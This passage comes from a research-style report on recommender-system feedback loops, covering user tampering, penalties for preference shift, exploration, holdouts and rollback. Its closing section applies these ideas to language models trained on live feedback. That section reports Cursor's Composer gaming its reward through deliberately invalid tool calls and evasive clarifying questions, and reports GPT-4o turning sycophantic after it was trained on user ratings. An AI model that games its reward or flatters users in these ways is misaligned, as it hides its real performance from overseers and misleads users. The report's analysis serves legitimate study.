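The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate and made the user base and users' interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Since a more accurate recommender might change its audience more anyway, the researchers compared drift at equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, the outer loop produced more drift than ordinary training did, and at low accuracy it produced less. Their explanation is that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive to change users. But a uniform audience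 is easier to predict, so drift itself raises accuracy, which makes accuracy an imperfect control.

In this setting, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift under the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Too little rotation can't explain the failure, because with 20 learners and selection every 10 steps, no learner met the same users twice between selections. The researchers point out that the 20 audiences grew apart, and a model that suits one audience may not suit the next.

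The experiments show that engineers can change what the whole system rewards without changing the model's objective, but they don't show that any deployed recommender is exploiting such an incentive. The researchers wrote the users' reactions into the simulation, which they call extremely crude, and the results held only when the mix of users changed faster than people's interests. Population-based training is also an unusually strong outer loop, because it copies the weights themselves many times in one training run.

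### Recommenders built for long-term engagement

Many companies now deliberately reward their recommenders for users' later behaviour. They often use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over time. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker of this kind on YouTube's watch page. It estimates the long-term value of each ranking from what people do during a session.

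*RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test on 40 million users of a video service, comparing reinforcement learning with a policy that looked only one step ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that rewards the long-run value of a user's relationship with a creator. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest gets a similar effect without reinforcement learning. Pinterest's rankers predict how much a person will save, download or screenshot later in the session and add those predictions to the score.

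| System | Later behaviour it rewards | Results of the live test |
|---|---|---|
| RecoMind | Viewing in the rest of the session | Videos watched +8.85%; views of at least 10 seconds +15.81% |
| Kuaishou short video | Lifelong value of each user-creator pair | Watch time +0.131%; weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest home page | Downloads and screenshots later in the session | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%; weekly users +0.1% |

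Rewarding later behaviour clearly raises engagement, sometimes by a lot, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from finding what people already liked and how much from changing what they like. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), better matching is the likelier explanation. The system used early signals to predict how many minutes people would spend on a new show over 60 days, and it gave more impressions to shows that later held their audience.

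One of Pinterest's rewards is close to an explicit reward for changing users. It doubles the training weight of examples in which someone engaged with a pin outside their established interests. The share of weekly users who were active in two or more areas of interest rose by 0.18 percent. Many people would welcome broader interests, and some of them may have had those interests all along.

A longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so only a system that counts the later loss will avoid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention this as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also prove, for a simple class of models, that if permanently changing a person leads to a higher average reward than leaving them alone, a system with a long enough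 horizon will always favour the change. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Polarising a user to please them later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender in a simulation where it had an incentive to change users. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user started with a set chance of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, the chance was 40 percent for the left-wing source and 10 percent for each of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75 percent.

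The recommender learned to do this in three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of article. It could not polarise the centrist user, and served their existing tastes instead.

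A rough calculation shows why session length matters. Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so ten reduce them by 3. If those ten raised the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40 to 75 percent, each later left-wing article would gain 0.35 expected clicks, and nine of them would make up for the loss. If only five recommendations remained in the session, the plan would lose clicks overall.

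The reward for this behaviour was apparently small. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, and it earned a similar number of clicks. That policy would have polarised users slightly by chance, so the comparison is imperfect. The learning algorithm still arrived at the polarising strategy each time they retrained it, although a milder one earned nearly as many clicks.

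The simulation assumes that opposing views polarise people. The researchers based this assumption on field studies of social media but simplified it heavily, and they don't claim to show how a real service behaves. They also criticise the earlier experiments by Krueger and colleagues for using small networks and population-based training instead of the reinforcement learning that recommenders use. Their own algorithm was also basic, and they chose it because it provably finds the best policy.

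Their definition of tampering suggests a practical test in which researchers train the same system twice, once with users whose interests respond to recommendations and once with users whose interests don't, and compare what it learns to recommend. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a similar criterion: whether a system adapts when the way it influences people changes. By that standard, even a recommender that aims to satisfy a user's original opinions can influence people in a goal-directed way if its click model learned from users already influenced by earlier recommendations.

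### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a recommender for such effects before release. They train a model on past sessions to predict how a person's preferences will develop, then use it to simulate how people would change under a new recommender. They judge the change by estimating how much people would have valued the items it shows them if they had kept their initial preferences, and if they had developed preferences under random recommendations instead. They use the preferences developed under random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change.

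The test used simulated users whose tastes could drift towards two points where their choices became more predictable and therefore more engaging. The table shows the value of what users chose, according to each set of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge | One step ahead | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
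| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31 percent, but users got nothing of value from it by their original standards. The penalised version, which trained on the sum of all three scores, kept people much closer to where they began. Its good results on the two lower rows are unsurprising, since those scores were part of its objective. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30 percent compared with plain reinforcement learning, a loss few companies would accept lightly.

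In practice, a company would have to rely on the learned model of its users, and here that model was less accurate for the unpenalised system, where accuracy mattered most. When the researchers trained both systems on simulated users from the learned model, it estimated the total of the unpenalised system's three scores at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two systems correctly.

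The choice of baseline is also a weakness. A random feed still influences people, and it too shifted users' interests in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. A strict rule against changing preferences would also forbid welcome changes. When Carroll, Foote and colleagues required a system to leave people's preferences exactly as they would have been without it, the only permitted policy in most of their examples was to do nothing.

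*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead removes the credit for changing people, without penalising change itself. It scores each action as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. In the two-video example, with cookery as the default, the rumour would score 0.18 (0.08 plus 0.10), less than cookery's 0.20. But beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal what the person would have done with unchanged preferences, so the company again needs a model of its users.

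*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total change in a person's preferences, compared with a baseline, and the change in any single step. This would limit how fast the user's preferences change, and it would apply however often the company updated its weights.

### What fast updates add

Each training example for a click model records whether a person clicked on one item, and updating the model every ten minutes instead of every day doesn't extend what its objective rewards. The update interval is a separate setting from the period over which the objective counts behaviour. A company can retrain a ranker once a month and still reward it for everything people do in a session.

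A recommender also doesn't need fast updates to exploit a reward for changing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans stopped training their recommender before they evaluated it, so its weights were fixed while it polarised users. It could still adjust to each user because its inputs recorded that user's clicks so far.

Speed matters more in the outer loop, where companies choose between models. At YouTube, Wang, Wu and colleagues have automated much of this work. Language models propose changes to the ranker's training method, structure and reward. The system then tests the most promising changes on live traffic and uses the results to decide what to test next. It can run about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten when engineers do the work themselves. Engineers now supply the initial idea and review the final results.

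In one case the system used only live results to tune four settings of the reward. In two weeks it found a combination that engineers had failed to find in several months. The change raised the main metric by 0.05 percent across YouTube and by 0.21 percent on the page concerned. The paper doesn't name these metrics or report whether users' interests changed. If some candidate settings raise the metrics by changing people, this process will tend to select them, even though nobody intended that.

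The selection is weaker than in the simulated news service, because it mostly picks settings rather than repeatedly copying whole models. It also has safeguards, such as limits on how far other metrics may move. But the prisoner's dilemma results suggest that keeping tests short would not solve the problem. If people have already spent a month with one version, even a one-day comparison includes the month's effects on them.

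A company can choose its update interval by experiment. Suppose it updates its model hourly for one group of users and daily for another, and after four weeks keeps the interval whose group used the app more. If hourly updates won partly by making people's habits narrower and easier to predict, the company would have unknowingly rewarded that change in its users. No published test shows this happening.

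Moving users between versions every day would be the live equivalent of context swapping. It would stop a version from benefiting from its own influence on users, but it would also hide slow damage. Pinterest found such damage when it began to penalise pins that people opened and left within a second. The first results on the home page looked good, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less often. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues then set a shorter threshold for those users, and the trend turned positive.

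### Why unrewarded drift can still do harm

Someone whose interests have narrowed may not care whether the recommender was rewarded for narrowing them. In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the recommender that looked only one step ahead also moved users towards the more predictable tastes, though less strongly. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyses a learning algorithm that treats each person's tastes as fixed. In the paper's model, tastes drift towards whatever people see, so the algorithm changes them anyway, and it can polarise them if it explores too little. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) shows, also in a model, that maximising clicks alone can shift people's preferences towards harmful content.

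These theoretical results assume that people are drawn to what they see, and leave out people's ability to resist. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) find that simulated users who notice the system's influence can limit it by consuming less of the recommended content, while still getting some value from the platform.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing an incentive is not enough. They compare a person's preferences to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. Their method is safe only if this comparison holds and accidental influence seldom does damage. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense.

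There is some evidence of accidental effects on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The recommender did not choose to run the campaign, so no one could have predicted the result by auditing its incentives.

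## Limiting amplification while keeping the model fresh

An audit of incentives would have missed that campaign's effects, so an operator also needs ways to limit the loop regardless of what the model's training rewards. Most of these methods are compatible with frequent updates. The table lists them in the order an operator might apply them.

| Measure | What it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
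| Recording propensities and reweighting | Training data | Noisier estimates |
| Exploration traffic | Training data and what people see | Some weaker recommendations |
| Holdout groups | Nothing directly; they measure effects on data and users | Worse or older feeds for a few people |
| Re-ranking | What people see, and so later data | Lower accuracy on past behaviour |
| Caps on weight changes | Faults and the speed of the loop | Slower learning |
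| Staged release, monitoring and rollback | Faults only | Delay, or brief exposure to bad updates |

Exploration and re-ranking reach users only by changing what they see. None of these measures acts directly on a person's interests.

### Weighting each response by its propensity

A propensity is the probability with which the system chose to show a given item in a given situation. Suppose items A and B compete for one slot, and the system picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 requests, it shows A 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and it shows B 100 times and gets 15. Raw clicks favour A. To estimate how many clicks each item would have received if the system had shown it every time, the operator divides by the propensity:

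estimated clicks = the sum, over all clicks on the item, of 1 / propensity

This gives 90/0.9, or 100, for A and 15/0.1, or 150, for B, so B looks like the better item.

Plain click rates would give the same answer here because the propensities never change. Real systems show an item mostly to people who are likely to click on it. Suppose half of 1,000 requests come from fans, who see an item with probability 0.9 and click 20 percent of the time when they see it. The other half come from people who see it with probability 0.1 and click 4 percent of the time. The item gets 92 clicks from 500 impressions, a rate of 18.4 percent. Dividing each group's clicks by its propensity gives 90/0.9 + 2/0.1, or 120 clicks per 1,000 requests. That is 12 percent, the true average across everyone.

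During training, the system divides each example's penalty by its propensity. An example about B then counts nine times as much as one about A. The method needs only one extra number in each log entry and doesn't slow down the updates.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compare a recommendation to a medical treatment, where doctors learn only how patients responded to the drugs they received. To test the method, they took a partly synthetic film dataset in which they knew every rating and hid about 95 percent of the ratings. They hid low ratings more often because people seldom rate films they dislike.

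One predictor rated some one-star films as five-star, and another rated the same number of four-star films as five-star. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. When averaged over only the visible ratings, the errors came out as 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look more accurate. With propensity weights, the averages matched the true values.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities because they had chosen them. An operator who didn't record them has to estimate them, but a rough estimate can still help. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* shows that, in a simplified setting, an estimate π′ of the true propensity π reduces the bias if it lies between π/(2 − π) and 1. For B, any estimate between 0.053 and 1 would do so. At 0.053, the corrected count would be about 285 clicks, which is 135 too many and so as far off as the uncorrected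 count of 15.

Reweighting corrects for which items the system showed and to whom. It doesn't correct for how a prominent position affects the response, unless the system also varies positions at random and records the probability of each placement. And if recommendations have changed what people like, their clicks reflect the new tastes, however the clicks are weighted.

### When the propensity is small or zero

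Even B's estimate of 150 clicks is uncertain. If the same 1,000 requests were repeated, chance would typically move B's estimate by about 38 clicks and A's by about 10, so B's lead of 50 could easily be luck.

Smaller propensities make this much worse. If the system showed B with probability 0.001, a single click on it would count as 1,000. The estimate would be zero about 86 percent of the time and at least 1,000 otherwise, so it would be useless on any particular day even though it would be right on average. A fast loop runs into this problem more often because each update learns from fewer impressions.

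Schnabel and colleagues also tested a steadier version, which divides the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of requests. If B happens to get 120 impressions instead of 100, and 18 clicks, the first method gives 180 clicks per 1,000 requests, while the steadier version still gives 150. The steadier version has a small bias. In their tests, it reduced the noise in estimates of rating error but not in estimates of ranking quality.

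No reweighting formula works when an item's propensity is zero, because the log contains no responses to the item. The estimate is then zero however good the item is. A ranker that always serves the highest scores gives most of the catalogue a propensity of zero, as happened to Video B in the first example of the loop after its ten unlucky impressions. An operator who wants to use propensities therefore has to add some randomness to the ranking.

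Pinterest's engineers reached a similar conclusion from experience. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how the company brings new pins into its feeds. They write that when a system badly underrates new content, it collects even less data on that content, and that reweighting or duplicating the few examples it has isn't enough.

### The value and cost of exploration

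Exploration creates the data needed for reweighting, but ordinary A/B tests tend to show only its downside. Users in the exploring group see some weaker recommendations, while any good videos they discover become available to both groups.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), a team at Google, got around this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, working on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users. They divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5 percent of users explored 5 percent of the catalogue. If they had explored all of it, each video would have received too little extra attention to matter.

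One group got the ordinary system, while the other had slots reserved for new and little-seen videos. A video was no longer eligible for these slots once it had received a set number of positive responses, and the team counted only the positive responses that came afterwards. Over three months, the reserved slots led to 48 percent more videos with over 10,000 of these later responses, and 54 percent more with over 10 million. So the extra videos stayed popular after the system stopped promoting them in this way.

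The team hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a larger supply of successful videos. The number of daily users predicted to be satisfied fell, and the loss grew over time. This evidence is indirect, because hiding random videos isn't the reverse of discovering new ones, and the satisfaction figures come from a model trained on surveys.

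A third experiment tests the effect of retraining more directly. The team kept separate logs for users with and without exploration and trained a model on each. They then ran both models in the same system with exploration turned off, so any difference in results came from the training data. The model trained on the exploratory log produced more satisfied users, and its advantage grew for three months. The experiment had no frozen control, though, so it doesn't show how much amplification the exploration prevented.

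Exploring new items can have little short-term effect on engagement. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a system that explored a tenth of a collection of roughly ten million new videos, using 6 percent of user traffic. Overall engagement fell by 0.05 percent. It fell much more in a similar test that used a slightly larger collection and only 2 percent of traffic, probably because each person had to see more unproven videos.

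Operators can also choose what to explore. Pinterest doesn't try every new pin. It predicts each pin's response rate from its content and other signals, combines the prediction with any early responses, and explores the most promising pins. Its ranker then adds a bonus that shrinks as impressions accumulate:

bonus = α / √(1 + β′ × impressions)

Here α sets the size of the bonus and β′, which is unrelated to the feedback coefficient, sets how fast it fades. With illustrative values of 0.05 for α and 0.1 for β′, video B's bonus after its ten unlucky impressions would be 3.5 percentage points. That would raise its score from 5 to 8.5 percent, just above the 8.2 percent total of an established video that scores 8 percent and has a bonus of 0.2 points after 10,000 impressions, so B would be shown again. If its next ten impressions also brought no clicks, its total would fall to 6.2 percent, below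 the established video again.

Pinterest counts the impressions in real time, so the bonus can shrink between deliveries of new weights. Otherwise, a video could collect thousands of exploratory impressions before the system counted the first one.

On Pinterest's related-pins page, better inputs to the ranker raised engagement with little-explored pins by 19 percent, while the simple bonus raised it by 3 percent. The comparison is rough because the figures are totals from separate launches over two years. One technique was to hide items' past response rates at random during training, which made the model rely more on the content itself. A ranker that scores new items fairly needs less exploration to correct it.

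Exploration makes the data more representative, but it doesn't necessarily protect the person who sees the feed. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, exploration didn't stop users' interests from drifting unless the pool of items kept growing.

### Keeping some people outside the loop

A holdout is a small group of users who don't get the current system, so that the operator can compare them with everyone else over a long period. A holdout that gets random recommendations provides data that the model's choices didn't shape, as *Epsilon non-Greedy* (2023) explains. One that gets recommendations from a frozen model can serve as the control in a live test of retraining.

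Random recommendations give users a worse service, and they yield little data about each item when the catalog is large. If a service has a billion impressions a day and ten million videos, and 1 percent of impressions are random, each video gets about one random impression a day. Choosing at random from each user's shortlist of a few hundred candidates would give more data on plausible items, but everything outside the shortlist would still have a propensity of zero.

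A small random group also does little by itself to damp a strong loop. In Lee and Zrnic's model, mixing in 1 percent of data that the ranker didn't influence would lower a feedback coefficient of 1.05 only to about 1.04. Bringing the coefficient below 1 would take about 5 percent. The group is more useful for testing and for estimating propensities, unless the operator gives its data extra weight.

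The model used for a frozen group goes out of date. The operator could freeze a fresh copy every few months, but each copy would carry the effects of the feedback loop up to the date it was frozen.

No published account seems to describe a production service that keeps a permanent group on random recommendations or a frozen model. Pinterest comes fairly close with a long-term holdout group that sees only pins created before the experiment began. To make the comparison fair, it removes the same number of pins at random from the other group's catalogue. In 2025, people who could see new pins had 18.5 percent more shopping sessions than the holdout group. Between 2024 and 2025, their advantage in successful sessions of all kinds grew by 24 percent in North America and 49 percent elsewhere, which Gudmundsson and colleagues attribute to their exploration system. Because the holdout freezes the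 content and not the model, it measures the value of new pins but provides little evidence about the effect of retraining.

Dividing the catalogue between groups, as Su and colleagues did, also has a drawback, because each group's recommendations come from a smaller catalogue. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) measured the effect by giving every group the same recommender but different shares of the creators. With a smaller share, views of exploratory posts fell by 1.2 percent and the number that people watched to the end fell by 19 percent, while engagement with established posts rose by about half a percent. Comparing two groups with equally small catalogues is still fair, but both get worse recommendations than they would in normal service. Gudmundsson and colleagues rejected the design for Pinterest partly for this reason.

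### Raising the places that few people visit

Re-ranking changes the order of the list after the model has scored it, so an operator can use it with any model and any update interval. Weng and colleagues tested a simple version in their restaurant simulation:

new score = (1 − λ) × model's score + λ × boost

The boost is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the previous four months. The model score and the boost are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the boost's share of the final score. Suppose a popular restaurant has a model score of 0.9 and a boost of 0.1, and a quiet one has a model score of 0.5 and a boost of 1. With λ at 0.35, the popular restaurant's final score is 0.62 and the quiet one's is 0.675, so the quiet one ranks higher.

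Weng and colleagues allowed the re-ranking to reduce each algorithm's accuracy by up to 15 percent. They measured accuracy by how high the algorithm ranked, in a list of 20, the restaurants that people later visited. The table shows the strongest setting within that limit for Boston. The figures in the column of venues still lost come from applying the reported reductions to the earlier results.

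| Algorithm | Accuracy lost | Reduction in lost venues | Venues still lost | Lost by the frozen model | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 11.3% | 58% | About 19% | 15.1% | −7.0% |
| ItemKNN | 13.7% | 54% | About 10% | 5.1% | −14.2% |
| UserKNN | 13.5% | 75% | About 15% | 19.3% | −3.6% |
| Markov | 14.5% | 73% | About 13% | 12.0% | +1.1% |

Re-ranking more than halved the loss of venues under every algorithm and lowered segregation under three of the four. It also brought the retrained models' losses close to those of the frozen models, and below them for UserKNN. Re-ranking would probably have helped the frozen models too, so this doesn't show that it removed the feedback loop. But it suggests that an operator can keep retraining every week and avoid most of the damage.

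A personalised alternative had little effect. It gave each resident a list with the same share of less popular venues as their own history, and the results ranged from 9 percent fewer lost venues to 1 percent more. Most people's histories contain few unpopular places, so lists that copy those proportions also contain few. A service that sets the diversity of each user's recommendations from their past clicks may therefore preserve the pattern it is meant to correct.

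These results come from one simulation per algorithm, in one city, with residents who always follow the recommendations. The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a suggestion counts as wrong if the person really went somewhere else, even if they would have liked the suggestion just as much. But nobody measured whether the simulated diners would have enjoyed the quieter restaurants. An operator would need a live test to find out.

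The boost also differs from Pinterest's bonus, which fades as a pin gets impressions, whether or not people respond. The restaurant boost depends on recent visitors, so a bad restaurant that everyone avoids would keep it indefinitely. On a video service with millions of poor uploads, a boost like this could waste a lot of people's time.

### Guarding the update

The remaining measures deal with the update itself. One is to cap how far the weights can move each time, which limits the damage from a bad batch of data. A cap also slows the loop. In the earlier example with 48 small steps a day and a feedback coefficient of 1.05, halving each step would cut the growth of a deviation from 5 percent a day to about 2.5 percent. Unlike regularisation, a cap doesn't change where the predictions settle. It would also make the model slower to learn about a breaking story. There is little published evidence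 on how caps perform in live recommenders.

Staged release is more common in software generally. The operator gives a new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and extends it to more users if nothing has gone wrong. Each stage takes time. To reliably detect a fall in the click rate from 10 to 9 percent, the operator needs about 13,500 impressions in each group, and more if many come from the same people. A trial on 1 percent of traffic collects that many in about two minutes on a service with a billion impressions a day, but takes more than a day on one with a million, which rules out ten-minute updates. The operator also has to keep the trial group's responses out of the main training log, as SONA's traffic filter does.

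Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, prioritised speed. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes its system, which serves more than a billion people a day and delivers a weight update to all its data centres in 2.4 seconds on average. This figure covers only delivery, not the full lag between a model's output and the resulting change in its weights.

In a 15-day live test, Tencent delayed one group's training data by 20 minutes. People with the fresher model spent 1.7 percent more time browsing videos than the delayed group, and the share of their recommendations posted within the last hour was 3.8 percent higher. Each group had 1 percent of traffic for both training and serving. This is good evidence that a delay of minutes can affect engagement, although Sima and colleagues give no margins of error. They didn't measure whether the fresher model amplified its own influence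 or changed users more.

Ekko saves time by skipping the usual check of each new version before release. Updates based on a few seconds or minutes of data can be noisy, so Tencent watches for harm afterwards:

1. A baseline model, trained on data that are several minutes older, serves a small amount of traffic, usually less than 1 percent.
2. Software compares measures such as viewing time and clicks for the baseline and the main model. It judges the main model healthy, corrupted or uncertain, and waits for enough evidence before it acts.
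3. If the main model is corrupted, the system sends requests to other models that are still healthy and pauses training.
4. Separate machines, which hold back the latest changes, identify what has changed since the last healthy state and restore only those weights.

This reverses a staged release, because nearly everyone gets the new weights at once and a few people keep the older ones for comparison. Tencent's engineers took 6.4 seconds to restore a model to its state one minute earlier, compared with 1,157 seconds to reload a full saved copy. Neither figure includes the time to notice the problem, which could easily be much longer than the repair.

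This system is designed to detect sudden faults and would probably miss a feedback loop. If a deviation grows by 5 percent a day, it grows by less than 0.02 percent in five minutes, so the main model and a baseline five minutes behind it would look the same. If amplification makes people watch for longer, a monitor based on viewing time would also fail to flag it. Detecting the loop would require a much older baseline and measures such as the number of items that have stopped receiving impressions.

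### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back a model restores its earlier weights but doesn't change the log. The log still holds people's responses to the faulty model's choices, so the model can learn the same mistake again when training resumes.

The lag makes this more likely. Suppose a service with a 45-minute lag, like Yandex Music, releases a faulty update at noon and rolls it back at 12:10. Most of the responses from those ten minutes won't reach the live weights until around 12:45, after the problem appears to be over.

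If operators record which version of the model produced each impression, they can later exclude the examples collected under a faulty version from training or give them less weight. Some of those examples are still good evidence of people's tastes, so excluding them all would discard useful data. Items that the faulty version didn't show may also need some exploration traffic, because the restored model has no new data on them.

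The faulty model's effects on users are harder to undo than its effects on the system. Users' viewing histories now include what the faulty model showed them, and the restored model takes those histories as input. Users may also have followed new accounts or formed new habits, and any change in their interests remains.

The campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* gives an idea of how long such effects can last. For one week in 2022, a Chinese short-video platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. Use of the app during those hours rose by almost 15 percent across the treatment group, although only 18 percent of the group received one of the videos. Eight weeks after the boost ended, use during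 those hours was still 3.6 percent higher than in the control group.

Gaming videos, which the platform's data linked to an interest in celebrities, also had a share of people's feeds about 4 percent larger than in the control group, both during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. This fits the researchers' view that the recommender had learned from the campaign. But people also watched a larger share of what they were offered in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that the people themselves had changed.

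The platform removed a ranking boost but kept training the model, so the experiment didn't test rolling back weights. It also had no control with frozen weights, so the effects of new weights can't be separated from those of new viewing histories. If the histories were the cause, restoring the old weights on the last day of the campaign would have made little difference.

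## Applying the record to language models trained on user feedback

Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Accepting a suggestion, pressing a thumbs-up button or complaining gives feedback much like a click does in a recommender system. Most companies don't feed these reactions straight back into the live model. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the normal practice as training a model and then deploying it with fixed weights, so it doesn't learn from being used. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that companies that ignore live feedback give up performance indefinitely.

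At least one company has built a loop that takes hours.

### Two fast loops at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. The editor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an account from September 2025, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

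0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The model chooses partly at random, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. The training calculation is valid only for choices made by the current version of the model, so every training step needs new data from a newly released version. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Its Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time.

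The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per request rose by only about 1 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. This is useful because bad suggestions distract programmers. But like AUC on live traffic, the acceptance rate depends on which suggestions each model shows, and a model that showed only those most likely to be accepted would have a very high rate.

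Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, has a slower loop. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turn users' reactions into rewards and adjust all the weights. They then test the new version on stored coding problems and release it unless it does significantly worse. The five hours include collecting the reactions, which usually come within an hour of an edit.

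In a live test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These are modest gains in sensible measures. Jackson and colleagues don't compare a five-hour interval with a longer one, so the test doesn't show how much the speed contributed.

They also describe two ways in which Composer exploited its reward, one of which involved tool calls. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

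In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often welcome. Engineers noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits had fallen steeply, and they changed the reward.

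Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain in live training than in a simulation, because real users object. Those objections help only if they affect the reward. In the first case, the system discarded the evidence before any user's annoyance could affect the reward.

Fast loops at other companies are much less well documented. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) offers an open-source recipe for training on accepted and rejected code, so companies other than Cursor could do this too. *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor, repeats the claim that xAI's chatbot improves every week from real-world use. The post doesn't establish whether xAI trains the weights on users' reactions or its engineers only use those reactions to decide what to fix.

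### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's loop was far slower. Between May 2024 and April 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. It released the last one over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

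According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

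OpenAI's usual checks missed the model's sycophancy. Tests on stored prompts looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and relied on the positive results. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained to gain approval, much as confounded clicks are a poor test of a recommender.

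After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback, while The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported users' complaints. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

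This is good evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery, but weaker evidence about a feedback loop. OpenAI can't say how much of the change came from the ratings, and it withdrew the version within days, so there is no sign that flattery in one update led to more in the next. A company with Composer's schedule could have released nine or ten updates between that Friday and Sunday. Whether those updates made the flattery worse would have depended on how many people pressed thumbs-down.

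### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

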